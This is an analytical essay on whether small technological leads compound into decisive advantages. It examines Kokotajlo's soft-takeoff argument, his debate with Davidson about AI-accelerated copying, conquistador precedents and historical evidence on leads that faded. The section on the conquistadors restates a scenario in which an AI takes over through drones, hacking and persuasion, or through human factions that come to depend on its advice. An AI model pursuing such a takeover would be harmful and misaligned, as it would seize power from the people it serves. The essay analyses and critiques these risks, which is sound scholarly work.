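Where Davidson borrows the size of Britain's gain, Kokotajlo borrows the length of a lead. Around 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano was saying that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Some people took this as a reason not to worry about one project dominating the world, because rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture and still put the chance that a single project would gain that advantage at 30 percent or more. ("Soft takeoff" means that AI progress accelerates gradually, without one sudden jump.)

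Kokotajlo starts by comparing armies from different dates using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thinks that if all of Germany in 1939 had travelled back to 1910, it would have had about the same advantage over everyone else combined.

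He concludes from this that a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could have conquered the world. No power was ever that far ahead, because there were always several leading powers holding each other in check.

He then calculates how long the lead would be if change were faster. Thirty years of progress would take three years at ten times the speed and just under four months at a hundred times, which gives his range for a decisive lead.

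Finally, he argues that an AI project could plausibly get and keep such a lead. Spies and leakers work inside human institutions, so he expects them to be only slightly faster than now, even if research runs 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. He also doesn't expect AI companies to come under much more pressure to sell their best technology. DeepMind, now part of Google, had never made a profit at the time, but its parent company kept funding it.

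Kokotajlo notes that Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks an AI project could protect its technology better because one organisation leaks far less than a whole economy.

The 30-year figure is the weakest part of this. It comes from imaginary wars, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. Germany in 1939 depended on imports and industries abroad that didn't exist in 1910, so its tanks and aircraft might soon have run short of supplies. The armies of 1910 would also have faced weapons they had never seen, whereas a real rival 30 years behind would have watched the leader's weapons develop, bought some and looked for ways to counter them.

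The conversion also overstates the power of ordinary leads at the slower end of his range. He describes a one-year gap as normal for technology projects. That gap equals only 10 industrial years at 10 times industrial speed, and reaches 30 only at 30 times. In his illustrative scenario, the lead then narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years. A speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make it 5 to 50 years.

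### What a faster pace does to a lead

The more serious mistake is treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time, which Kokotajlo corrected in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A follower that is 300 ideas behind needs three years to catch up if it gains 100 a year, but only 0.3 years if it gains 1,000. To stay three years ahead at the faster pace, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

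The same example shows why the 2019 conversion doesn't help the leader. Thirty years of progress at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, which we can take as the size of a decisive lead.

| Ideas the follower gains per year | Time to make up 300 ideas | Time to make up a decisive 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years |

A faster pace shortens the lead time a leader needs, but it shortens the lead time the leader has by the same factor. In every row, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo had compared the lead held in the first row with the lead needed in the second or third. In the discussion under his correction, he agreed that a model tying a decisive advantage to the lead in ideas would probably be better.

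The leader can still widen its lead from 300 ideas to 3,000 if it finds enough ideas that its rival doesn't get. This is hard when most discoveries are public. Suppose that, after the speed-up, both projects get 900 ideas a year from published research, while the leader finds 100 more in secret and the follower finds 80. After three years, the leader is 360 ideas ahead instead of 300. But the follower now gains 980 ideas a year, so it needs only about four and a half months to gain 360.

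Kokotajlo therefore concluded that, at least for a project that produces only a small part of overall progress, staying three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past. He also still expected research to speed up more than leaks and spying, but he was no longer sure that this difference would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

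The correction is much less of a problem for a leader whose speed-up is private. Suppose two projects are level and each gains 100 ideas a year. One then automates its research and starts to gain 10,000 a year, while the other does not. Six months later, the first has gained 5,000 ideas and the second 50. If the second now automates too and gains ideas at the same rate, it will take about six months to reach the leader's present position.

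The lead is only six months, but it contains almost 50 years of progress at the old pace. That much progress amounts to well over the 3,000 ideas that counted as decisive. So Kokotajlo's correction applies to a leader that speeds up together with everyone else, and much less to one that automates its research first and shares little. How well the second kind of leader is protected depends on what its rivals can copy during those six months.

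### Whether AI would speed up copying

Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about this in 2025, after Davidson's article appeared. Davidson had said that preventing diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. Kokotajlo replied that much of the diffusion would be too slow to matter anyway. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still take about as long as they do now to buy a new Chinese product, take it apart, work out how it was made and set up their own production. By then the product would be far out of date.

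He also expected leaks to stop. Once AI systems had replaced the research staff, no human employee would know the important secrets, so a foreign government couldn't get them through a human spy. Breaking into the leader's computers would also be harder, because better AI would be defending them.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspected they account for only a small part of diffusion. Companies reveal much more when they sell and publicise their products. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies a machine starts with the machine, or at least with some clues about how it works, and can use AI to do the rest.

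It turned out that Kokotajlo had pictured the followers as human engineers, while Davidson had pictured engineers with powerful AI of their own. Kokotajlo accepted that diffusion might speed up almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil all had AI as good as the leader's, but he didn't think they would have it in time.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how good the follower's AI is while the leader is ahead. The quality of that AI makes a large difference. Suppose a product takes two years to copy at human speed, and the leader is progressing 100 times faster than before.

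| How much AI speeds up copying | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress meanwhile, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 years | 200 |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 20 |
| 100 times | 1 week | 2 |

In the last row the follower is no worse off than it was before AI. In the first, copying is almost useless.

Davidson's main example had the United States reaching superhuman AI first and China six months later, with both selling AI to European companies. Kokotajlo thought AI six months behind would be nowhere near good enough. He used figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. When the leading project in that scenario is improving its algorithms at 100 times the human rate, a project six months behind still hasn't quite matched the best human researchers. He granted that research ability is only a rough stand-in for skill at copying products.

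Davidson largely accepted this for an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that a six-month gap would be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. With an advantage of that size, he found it plausible that Germany would copy too slowly even with Chinese AI. If AI progress were slower, the same six months would give the leader a much smaller advantage, and the follower's AI would be more useful. Kokotajlo called the scenario an "extremely unconfident best guess", so we can't use it to settle how much a six-month lead is worth.

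The follower might not have to use inferior AI, because the leader might sell it access to its own. Davidson thought this likely if two American projects were about equally advanced, since each would want the customers. A single American project might also sell its AI to German companies that used it to copy other American companies' products, because it would lose little. But a project that was developing all the new technology itself would have a strong reason to refuse. How much followers can copy therefore depends partly on how many leaders there are and what they sell.

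### What might stay slow

Copying designs faster wouldn't remove every delay. To use a design, someone has to build the factory, install the machines, find the materials and connect the power. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project passed on what they learned about the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and produce its own plutonium.

This could protect a leader that already has the factories, but an AI developer starts with software and data centres, and needs most of the same physical things its rivals need. If factories are slow to build, the leader is slow to turn better AI into more output or weapons, and its rivals have longer to catch up on the AI.

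Davidson's Forethought article roughly calculates whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of machinery, buildings and other physical capital, and has nine months before its rivals' AI catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company would have to double its own every month to overtake it. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should have begun after a burst of further software progress, when AI could design much better machines. This raised his estimate of the company's chances, but he would still have bet against it.

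The two also disagreed about companies like ASML, which the leader might need for advanced chips. Davidson argued that ASML keeps much of its knowledge in its employees' heads and on machines without an internet connection, where hackers can't easily get it. He also argued that going around ASML to its suppliers would take months, because ASML built up its factories from many years of the suppliers' output, and that ASML could wait six months and work with the second-placed developer instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or outbid it for its suppliers, and that superhuman AI would be very good at lobbying and persuasion.

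Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree partly about timing. Davidson thinks rapid software progress might run out years before the industrial expansion does, which would give other countries time to get equally good AI and use it to copy the leader. Kokotajlo expects the two to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival's AI caught up, the leader might already produce more than half of the world's output, measured by its usefulness for further growth. He put the chance that superhuman AI could invent and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology in less than three months at between 5 and 50 percent. History can't narrow that range much, because in every historical case people did the inventing and most of the building.

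Some of the slowest processes are social. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that how quickly countries adopted technologies depended mainly on their people's education and skills, their type of government, their openness to trade and whether they already had the technologies that came before. AI might make up for some missing skills fairly quickly, but it is harder to see how it would change a country's type of government or provide a working electricity grid within six months.

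Governments also need time to notice a rival's lead, agree on how serious it is, and respond by passing export controls, funding a project of their own or forming an alliance. When leads lasted for decades, governments could try one policy, see it fail and try another. A six-month lead might be over before a legislature finished its first debate. That would matter little if the lead faded, but if the leader could do something irreversible in those six months, its rivals might never get to use the slower remedies that worked before.

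## Case histories of conquest by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) looks for historical examples of small forces that won quickly and chooses Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. All three fought in the early sixteenth century with roughly a thousand European soldiers or fewer.

Kokotajlo was answering a view that he describes in the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On this view, a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined, and an AI that starts out in a laboratory with little money could get that much only through godlike intelligence or technology. Davidson applies a similar test to economies, saying a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

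Kokotajlo wrote the 2020 post after reading Wikipedia articles, so his accounts need checking against historians' work. The figures below are his, except those for Pizarro's allies, which come from historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 (to the end of Inca resistance) | 1506–1515 |
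| Europeans | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | Under 1,000, later over 4,000, at the siege of Cuzco | No figure given |

### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés defied his superiors and landed in Mexico in 1519, hoping to conquer the Aztec empire and its several million people. The archaeologist Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Cortés entered the territory of the city-state of Tlaxcala in early September, and that Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards and then joined them.

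Carballo explains that Tlaxcala had kept itself out of the Aztec empire for decades, so Kokotajlo is mistaken in describing it as a city that was thinking about rebelling. Tlaxcala gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to, because its leaders saw a chance to overturn the existing order to their own advantage.

Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés took the emperor Montezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him, though Restall has argued that Montezuma was never a prisoner. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards and drove them out. They suffered heavy losses and recovered in Tlaxcala.

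The final siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, between one in 80 and one in 200 of the attackers were Spanish. He puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000, so the armies may well have been about the same size.

The Spaniards did bring things their allies lacked. A Spanish shipbuilder organised the building of 13 boats to fight on the lake around the city. Kokotajlo tested his views against a history book in a later post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, and judged these boats extremely important and perhaps necessary. He also thought the cannons were useful for knocking down fortifications but handheld guns made little difference.

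The siege of Tenochtitlan ended Aztec rule but did not give Spain firm control of Mexico. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the Spanish conquests. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the city's fall as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Restall argues in his book that the Spaniards were still trying to complete their conquests throughout the sixteenth century. Tlaxcala spent the rest of that century defending its partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic", but Spain eventually broke its treaties with its allies.

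### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532, during an epidemic and just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro said he came in peace, and Atahualpa let him approach. The Spaniards then ambushed Atahualpa, killed his unarmed attendants and took him prisoner. For months they gave orders through him. They eventually killed him and took Cuzco, the capital, in alliance with some Inca generals.

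The Spaniards next ruled through Manco Inca, until he escaped and led a revolt. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco in 1536, but he couldn't retake it. Restall thinks Manco would probably have wiped out Pizarro's forces there if they had lacked Andean allies. The allies' numbers grew during the siege because two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides.

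Restall rejects the popular idea that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. In Peru, for example, Pizarro captured the emperor within months of arriving, but Kokotajlo himself dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572, 40 years later. In the meantime, the Spaniards fought a civil war among themselves, and the Incas kept resisting from their stronghold at Vilcabamba.

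### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese navigator Vasco da Gama sailed around Africa and reached India in 1498. Portugal had little more than a million people in the mid-fifteenth century, according to The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019), and the empires around the Indian Ocean were far richer and more populous. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade and shut everyone else out.

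Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513, which overstates his progress. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. But his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515, the year he died.

These were still remarkable victories. Albuquerque's enemies usually had more men, and in several battles they had more cannons and gunpowder. Kokotajlo says local allies were crucial here too.

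But Albuquerque never tried to conquer an empire. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* describes the places Portugal took by force as "small and weak states". Portugal obtained Macao, on the coast of China, through bribery and negotiation. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans came to dominate the sea by default, because the large land powers had little interest in fighting or trading there. According to StrategyPage's review of his book, Europeans in Africa and Asia mostly got small coastal footholds.

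Albuquerque's campaigns therefore support a narrower claim than the other two cases. A small force with better ships could seize valuable ports and hold them for a long time, provided the great empires nearby didn't care enough to take them back.

### What Kokotajlo infers about AI

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is attacking and is divided by infighting. Its technology and diplomacy need to be only somewhat better than its enemies'.

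He thinks an AI might likewise take over using only better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people, without inventing anything as exotic as self-replicating nanobots. The war could also be between human factions. One might follow the advice of AI systems, defeat the others and then find that the AI systems were in charge.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience dealing with unfamiliar societies. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own expedition, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs.

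The evidence for this diplomatic advantage is mixed. Kokotajlo checked his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* and found that the Aztecs had badly misjudged Spanish weapons and tactics, but he marked his prediction about their diplomacy "unclear".

Kokotajlo checked his claims against a book by the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott, which was also a questionable test. Dyck complains that writers in Prescott's tradition made brave, resourceful European men the main actors and gave Indigenous people only secondary roles. Anyone who learns the story from Prescott is likely to conclude that the conquerors were unusually cunning. Kokotajlo later said that he had read three long histories and that his original claims were correct.

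Carballo has another explanation for why the Spaniards' allies misjudged them. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually demanded tribute but left its subjects' politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect a similar arrangement after a Spanish victory, but Spain intended to rule directly. They could have made this mistake even if Cortés had been a poor diplomat.

The technological advantage may also have been bigger than Kokotajlo suggests. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas. By his own account, the Aztecs never quite learned to use pikes against cavalry, though he thinks that would probably have helped them most.

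### The objection from disease

Several readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which Indigenous Americans had no immunity. Sharman also includes disease among the causes of European expansion there. In Peru, smallpox spread ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

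Kokotajlo correctly replies that disease had nothing to do with Albuquerque's success, but Albuquerque was only taking ports. His is the only case without an epidemic and also the only one in which no empire fell, so it can't show that Cortés or Pizarro would have won without disease.

Kokotajlo's reply about Mexico is better. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital only after the Spaniards had established themselves there and been driven out, and it killed their allies as well as their enemies. After reading Prescott, he put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50 percent.

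Kokotajlo argued that in Peru the epidemic mattered mainly because it reduced the number of Inca troops and started a civil war. Even if it had cost the empire 90 percent of its strength, the Incas would still have been far stronger on paper than 168 Spaniards. One critic answered that an empire can lose far more than 90 percent of its strength when 90 percent of its people die, because the survivors may be too sick, hungry and leaderless to organise. Kokotajlo thought the death toll by that point was closer to half the population.

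Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after more reading. It seems worth keeping, because Pizarro arrived during a civil war and Cortés found a powerful state that was already hostile to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo is right that wars and rebellions are common enough for the conclusion to matter even with this limit, but we can't tell from these cases what Pizarro or Cortés would have achieved against a united enemy.

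Disease may have mattered more after the main battles. Kokotajlo wondered whether it helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate Mexico once Tenochtitlan had fallen. He also thinks it later left too few Native people to compete with the influx of European settlers. That would help explain why Europeans stayed in control rather than how they won.

### The objection from allied armies

Carballo says the fall of the Aztec empire would have been impossible without Native allies. Restall has since gone further and, according to HistoryNet, sees Cortés as a mediocre and very lucky captain who survived a civil war among Indigenous peoples. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman applies a similar argument to European expansion as a whole. He thinks that before the Industrial Revolution this expansion depended on local support and on deference to powerful non-Western states, and he dismisses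 the military innovations central to Hoffman's explanation.

If local armies did most of the fighting, it seems misleading to say that a small force conquered an empire. Kokotajlo replies that gaining allies was part of the method. In his talk, he describes military takeover as convincing people to obey you. A conqueror can defeat one rival, gain allies from the victory and use them against the next. Cortés's side grew from about 500 people to more than 80,000 in two years.

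Cortés is a clear counterexample to the claim that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else, but not to the claim that a conqueror must have more by the end, because by the final siege he was fighting alongside an army that may have been as large as the enemy's. Someone could therefore accept everything Kokotajlo says about Mexico and still believe that an AI would have to gather most of the world's power before it could rule the world. But the case does undermine the assumption that the AI would have to produce all of that power itself.

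The Spaniards' local allies also had their own plans. Dyck reports that Restall now considers the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders were often the ones who formed the alliances. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped the Spaniards defeat neighbouring peoples and later rebelled against the Spaniards twice.

The Spaniards had more trouble where there was no empire to take over. In Yucatan, they had to make a series of unreliable alliances with Maya families that each controlled a small area, and they never gained control of the whole peninsula. Divisions within an empire had given them allies elsewhere, but Yucatan's many small powers had no single capital or emperor to capture.

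### Possibility, frequency and compounding

The cases of Cortés and Pizarro are enough to show that a few hundred outsiders can end up ruling an empire. They also suggest how this happens. The outsiders have weapons that make them useful allies, they find people who resent the strongest local power, and each victory brings them more support.

The cases can't show how often small forces succeed, because Kokotajlo started from famous successes, though he denies cherry-picking them. Other expeditions went badly. In 1534, Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died crossing the snow-covered Andes, and a rival Spanish commander got there first.

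Sudden conquest also differs from a compounding lead because it only needs an advantage that is big enough at the time of the attack, even if that advantage is shrinking. A leader whose lead compounds can wait without losing its advantage.

The Spanish advantage was probably shrinking. The Aztecs learned from their defeats, and Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs had watched the Spaniards for 20 years beforehand, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. If he is right, delay would have helped the defenders.

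The number of people fighting alongside the Spaniards grew as they won. After Tenochtitlan fell, Tlaxcalans joined further wars of conquest from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. This resembles contests in which each win provides resources for the next. But winning didn't improve Spanish weapons, and support could also shrink, since some cities that joined Cortés later abandoned him.

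Portugal's kings made monopoly profits from the Asian spice trade and could spend them on more ships and forts, so Portugal may seem a better example of a compounding lead. To show that the lead compounded, we would need evidence that these profits increased Portugal's advantage over its rivals. Portugal kept a foothold in Asia until 1999, as The Diplomat points out, but this shows only that some of its gains lasted.

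None of these conquests depended on the Great Divergence. Albuquerque, Cortés and Pizarro won their main victories more than 150 years before Europe's richest regions pulled ahead of China's. Someone can therefore fear that an AI could take over in this way without believing that small leads usually grow. Even if rivals were certain to catch up in six months, the leader might attack before then.

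## Comparisons that include leads that faded

People chose both Kokotajlo's conquistadors and western Europe as examples because they won, which is selection on the outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examines how this kind of selection has misled political scientists. It tests well-known arguments based on selected cases against wider sets of cases.

Her simplest example is about labour unions. Scholars wanted to know why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so fast. All five governments had kept tight control over workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow. They also had plausible explanations, for example that foreign investors wanted a docile workforce.

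Five successes show that some fast-growing countries repressed labour, but not whether slow-growing countries repressed it just as much. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. She left out Communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. In this wider group, repression explained only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and countries that repressed labour more grew slightly more slowly.

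Choosing cases by region can be just as misleading. Among East Asian countries alone, repression explained 56 percent of the variation. But East Asia was growing unusually fast, so choosing countries from that region came close to choosing successes. Studying only western European states after 1500 carries the same risk.

The choice of end date matters too. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's history that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His data stopped in 1961, after two years of fairly low inflation, and Chile had hyperinflation in the 1970s. Stories of European dominance that stop in 1914 have a similar problem, because Europeans later lost nearly all their overseas colonies.

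Geddes also tested a theory by starting from the supposed cause and checking how often the effect followed. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that seemed to have that structure and found eight cases in which one of them lost a war and was invaded or gave up territory. Only one of these defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes doesn't claim to have refuted Skocpol, because she didn't choose the countries at random and her measure of threat was crude. But her method does give a rate, one in eight, which can't be calculated from a study of three revolutions.

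### Sixteen states and four wars

Suppose 16 equally strong states each fight four wars against outsiders, with an even chance of winning each war. On average, one state will win all four. A historian of that state could probably find a good reason for each victory.

Now suppose victories help a state win later wars, so a state that has won all its wars so far has a 70 percent chance of winning the next.

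| Average number of states that have won | Chance alone | Each win helps |
|---|---|---|
| The first war | 8 | 8 |
| The first two | 4 | 5.6 |
| The first three | 2 | 3.9 |
| All four | 1 | 2.7 |

An unbeaten state has the same record in both columns, so we can't tell from its record whether its early wins helped it. The existence of at least one unbeaten state is only weak evidence of snowballing. At least one appears 64 percent of the time by chance alone and 95 percent of the time when each win helps, so finding one multiplies the odds in favour of snowballing by only about 1.5.

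The states that won their first war are more informative. If half of them win their second, the first win probably didn't help, and if 70 percent do, it may have. But eight states are too few for a confident conclusion, because six or more of them would win again 14 percent of the time by chance alone. With 40 such states, at least 70 percent would win again by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

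Even in a long list of wars, the states that keep winning may have been stronger from the start, rather than strengthened by their first victory. Suppose that half of the states have an 82 percent chance of winning every war they fight, and the other half have an 18 percent chance. About 70 percent of first-round winners will then win again, although the first victory did not improve their chances. To separate this from snowballing, we would need first wars decided by something unrelated to strength, such as a storm that sank one side's fleet.

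### Leads that ended

Under the Song dynasty, which ruled China from 960 to 1279, Chinese sailors used the compass and printers used movable type. Jurchen invaders took the rich capital, Kaifeng, and the rest of the north in 1127, and the Mongols finished conquering the south in 1279.

Conquest doesn't fully explain how China lost its technological lead, because the Chinese kept most of their technology. Other people acquired it too. By 1500, for example, western Europe and most of the Arab world had adopted gunpowder, according to *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010).

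For most of the century after da Gama's voyage, Portugal was the only European country that regularly used the sea route around Africa to India. In the 1590s Jan Huygen van Linschoten, a Dutchman who had worked for the archbishop of Goa, published Portuguese sailing directions, and Dutch and English trading companies soon followed. The Portuguese crown had also passed to the king of Spain in 1580, which drew Portugal into Spain's long war with the Dutch. Portugal lost Hormuz to Persia and England in 1622 and Malacca to the Dutch in 1641.

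*The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) attributes western Europe's rise between 1500 and 1850 largely to countries with access to the Atlantic. Portugal had that access and a long head start in trade with Asia, but it did not stay ahead.

The Dutch Republic, Europe's richest country in 1700, took over much of Portugal's trade. But it was small, and its larger neighbours wanted its trade. England restricted Dutch shipping by law from 1651 and fought three wars against the republic between 1652 and 1674. France invaded in 1672, and again in 1795, when the republic fell. By the early nineteenth century, Britain was richer per head.

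The Dutch lead looks less like a failure if we consider the region instead of the country. *Urbanization Citizenship and Economic Growth in the Long Run* describes a common view among scholars that western Europe's progress came from a succession of commercial societies, starting in northern Italy and the Low Countries and ending with industrial Britain. On this view, each society built on what earlier ones had done. The region could keep advancing while individual leaders fell behind, because their methods spread to their neighbors.

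These three cases are also a selected sample, since anyone looking for leads that faded will find some. They refute the claim that leads always grow, but they can't show how often leads fade.

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, the sociologist Goldstone (2002) calls a temporary burst of growth an "efflorescence". He argues that the new basis of their growth, not growth itself, set Western economies apart after 1800. That basis combined fossil-fuel engines, the use of experimental science in production, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He thinks this combination developed only in Britain and was unlikely to develop anywhere else.

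If Goldstone is right, Britain's growth lasted because Britain had something earlier leaders lacked, not because it was ahead. Britain's steam engines may still have created a feedback loop, for example by pumping water out of coal mines and so providing more fuel for engines, but other countries could eventually build or buy the same engines.

### Predicting forward from 1500

A better way to estimate how often leads last is to measure many countries at an early date and see where they ended up. Comin, Easterly and Gong did this for more than 100 countries, based on the technologies each had in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500. Their 1500 list has 24 technologies in transport, communications, industry and war, including paper, steel, the compass and muskets. It also has a scale for farming, from hunting and gathering up to the plough. They gave each of the five sectors equal weight and scored each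 country between 0 and 1. They used today's borders, so Mexico gets the Aztecs' score, and where several cultures lived within those borders, they used the most advanced one.

Technology in 1500 explains 18 percent of the variation in countries' income per head in 2002. Comin and colleagues measure income in logarithms, so this figure describes ratios between countries' incomes. Having all of the technologies in 1500, rather than none, is associated with about five times the income. The technology scores for 1000 BC and AD 0 predict technology in 1500 but don't reliably predict income in 2002.

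The prediction improves greatly if the scores are based on where people's ancestors lived instead of where they live now. Most Australians today descend from people who lived elsewhere in 1500, so Comin and colleagues gave each country the average score of the places its present population came from. Technology in 1500 then explains 50 percent of the variation in income. Having all of the technologies rather than none is associated with 26 times the income, or between 6 and 13 times after allowing for geography.

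This is good evidence that large technological advantages can last for centuries, but it overstates what someone could have predicted in 1500, because the adjustment uses later migrations. Europeans moved in large numbers to North America and Australia, and many of the people already living there died. The adjusted figures therefore give a lot of weight to the groups that expanded and little to those that were nearly wiped out, which reintroduces some selection on the outcome. A forecast from the 1500 scores alone would have been limited to 18 percent.

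The list of technologies may also favour the eventual winners. It includes ships that could cross the Atlantic, ships that could cross the Pacific and warships with heavy guns, which a person would list if they already knew that Europeans conquered much of the world by sea. Comin and colleagues also counted the ocean-going ships as one technology and found no significant change in their results.

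Most of the differences they measured were also large. On the ancestry-adjusted index, Western Europe scored 0.92 in 1500 and sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.30. Their comparison of four old centres of civilisation is more useful for studying small leads.

| Technology score (Comin and colleagues) | 1000 BC | AD 0 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
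| Indian subcontinent | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In 1000 BC the Middle East and North Africa were slightly ahead of China in technology and far ahead of western Europe. By 1500 western Europe led and the old leader had fallen well behind. The early scores are rough, because Comin and colleagues assumed that every region with written history was at the technological frontier. Four regions are also too few to estimate how often narrow leads grow. But these four don't support the idea that they usually do.

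### Whether technology itself kept countries ahead

A country that was ahead in 1500 and is ahead now might resemble the states with an 82 percent chance in every war. It may have had better institutions or geography all along. Comin and colleagues use a simple model to separate this from an effect of the technology itself:

New technology = (existing technology)^γ × other advantages + chance

If γ (gamma) is above 1, countries with more technology grow faster in percentage terms, and their lead over other countries widens. At exactly 1, the lead stays constant as a ratio. Below 1, followers catch up. Comin and colleagues think their results suggest a value of about 1, and add that a higher value would soon make growth implausibly explosive.

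To test whether old technology helps a country adopt new technology, they compared sectors within the same country. If a country was better at transport than at farming in 1500 and still is, the reason can't be something that helps all its sectors equally, such as secure property rights. They found that such advantages persist. After allowing for everything that affects the country as a whole, an extra 10 points in a sector in 1500 goes with about 3 extra points today.

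This is the best evidence in the study that being ahead can itself keep a country ahead, though a factor that favoured one sector more at some dates than at others could still confound it. The scores for 1500 record whether a country had a technology, while the modern ones record how much it uses, so we can't tell exactly how much of the advantage survived, but a fall from 10 points to 3 is not evidence that it grew.

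### The reversal among former colonies

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) looked only at countries that Europeans had colonised and found that the places that were richest in 1500 tend to be relatively poor today.

Nobody has good income figures for most former colonies in 1500, so "Reversal of Fortune" uses two substitutes. For 41 former colonies, it uses the estimated share of people living in towns of at least 5,000, and for 91, the number of people per unit of farmable land. The rationale is that only a productive region could feed large towns or a dense population.

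A former colony whose urban share was 10 percentage points lower in 1500 was about twice as rich in 1995. For example, about 9 percent of people in Guatemala lived in towns in 1500, while Uruguay had no towns. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that Guatemala was about 40 percent richer than Uruguay in 1500, but by 1995 Uruguay was about twice as rich as Guatemala. The pattern still holds, though more weakly, without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

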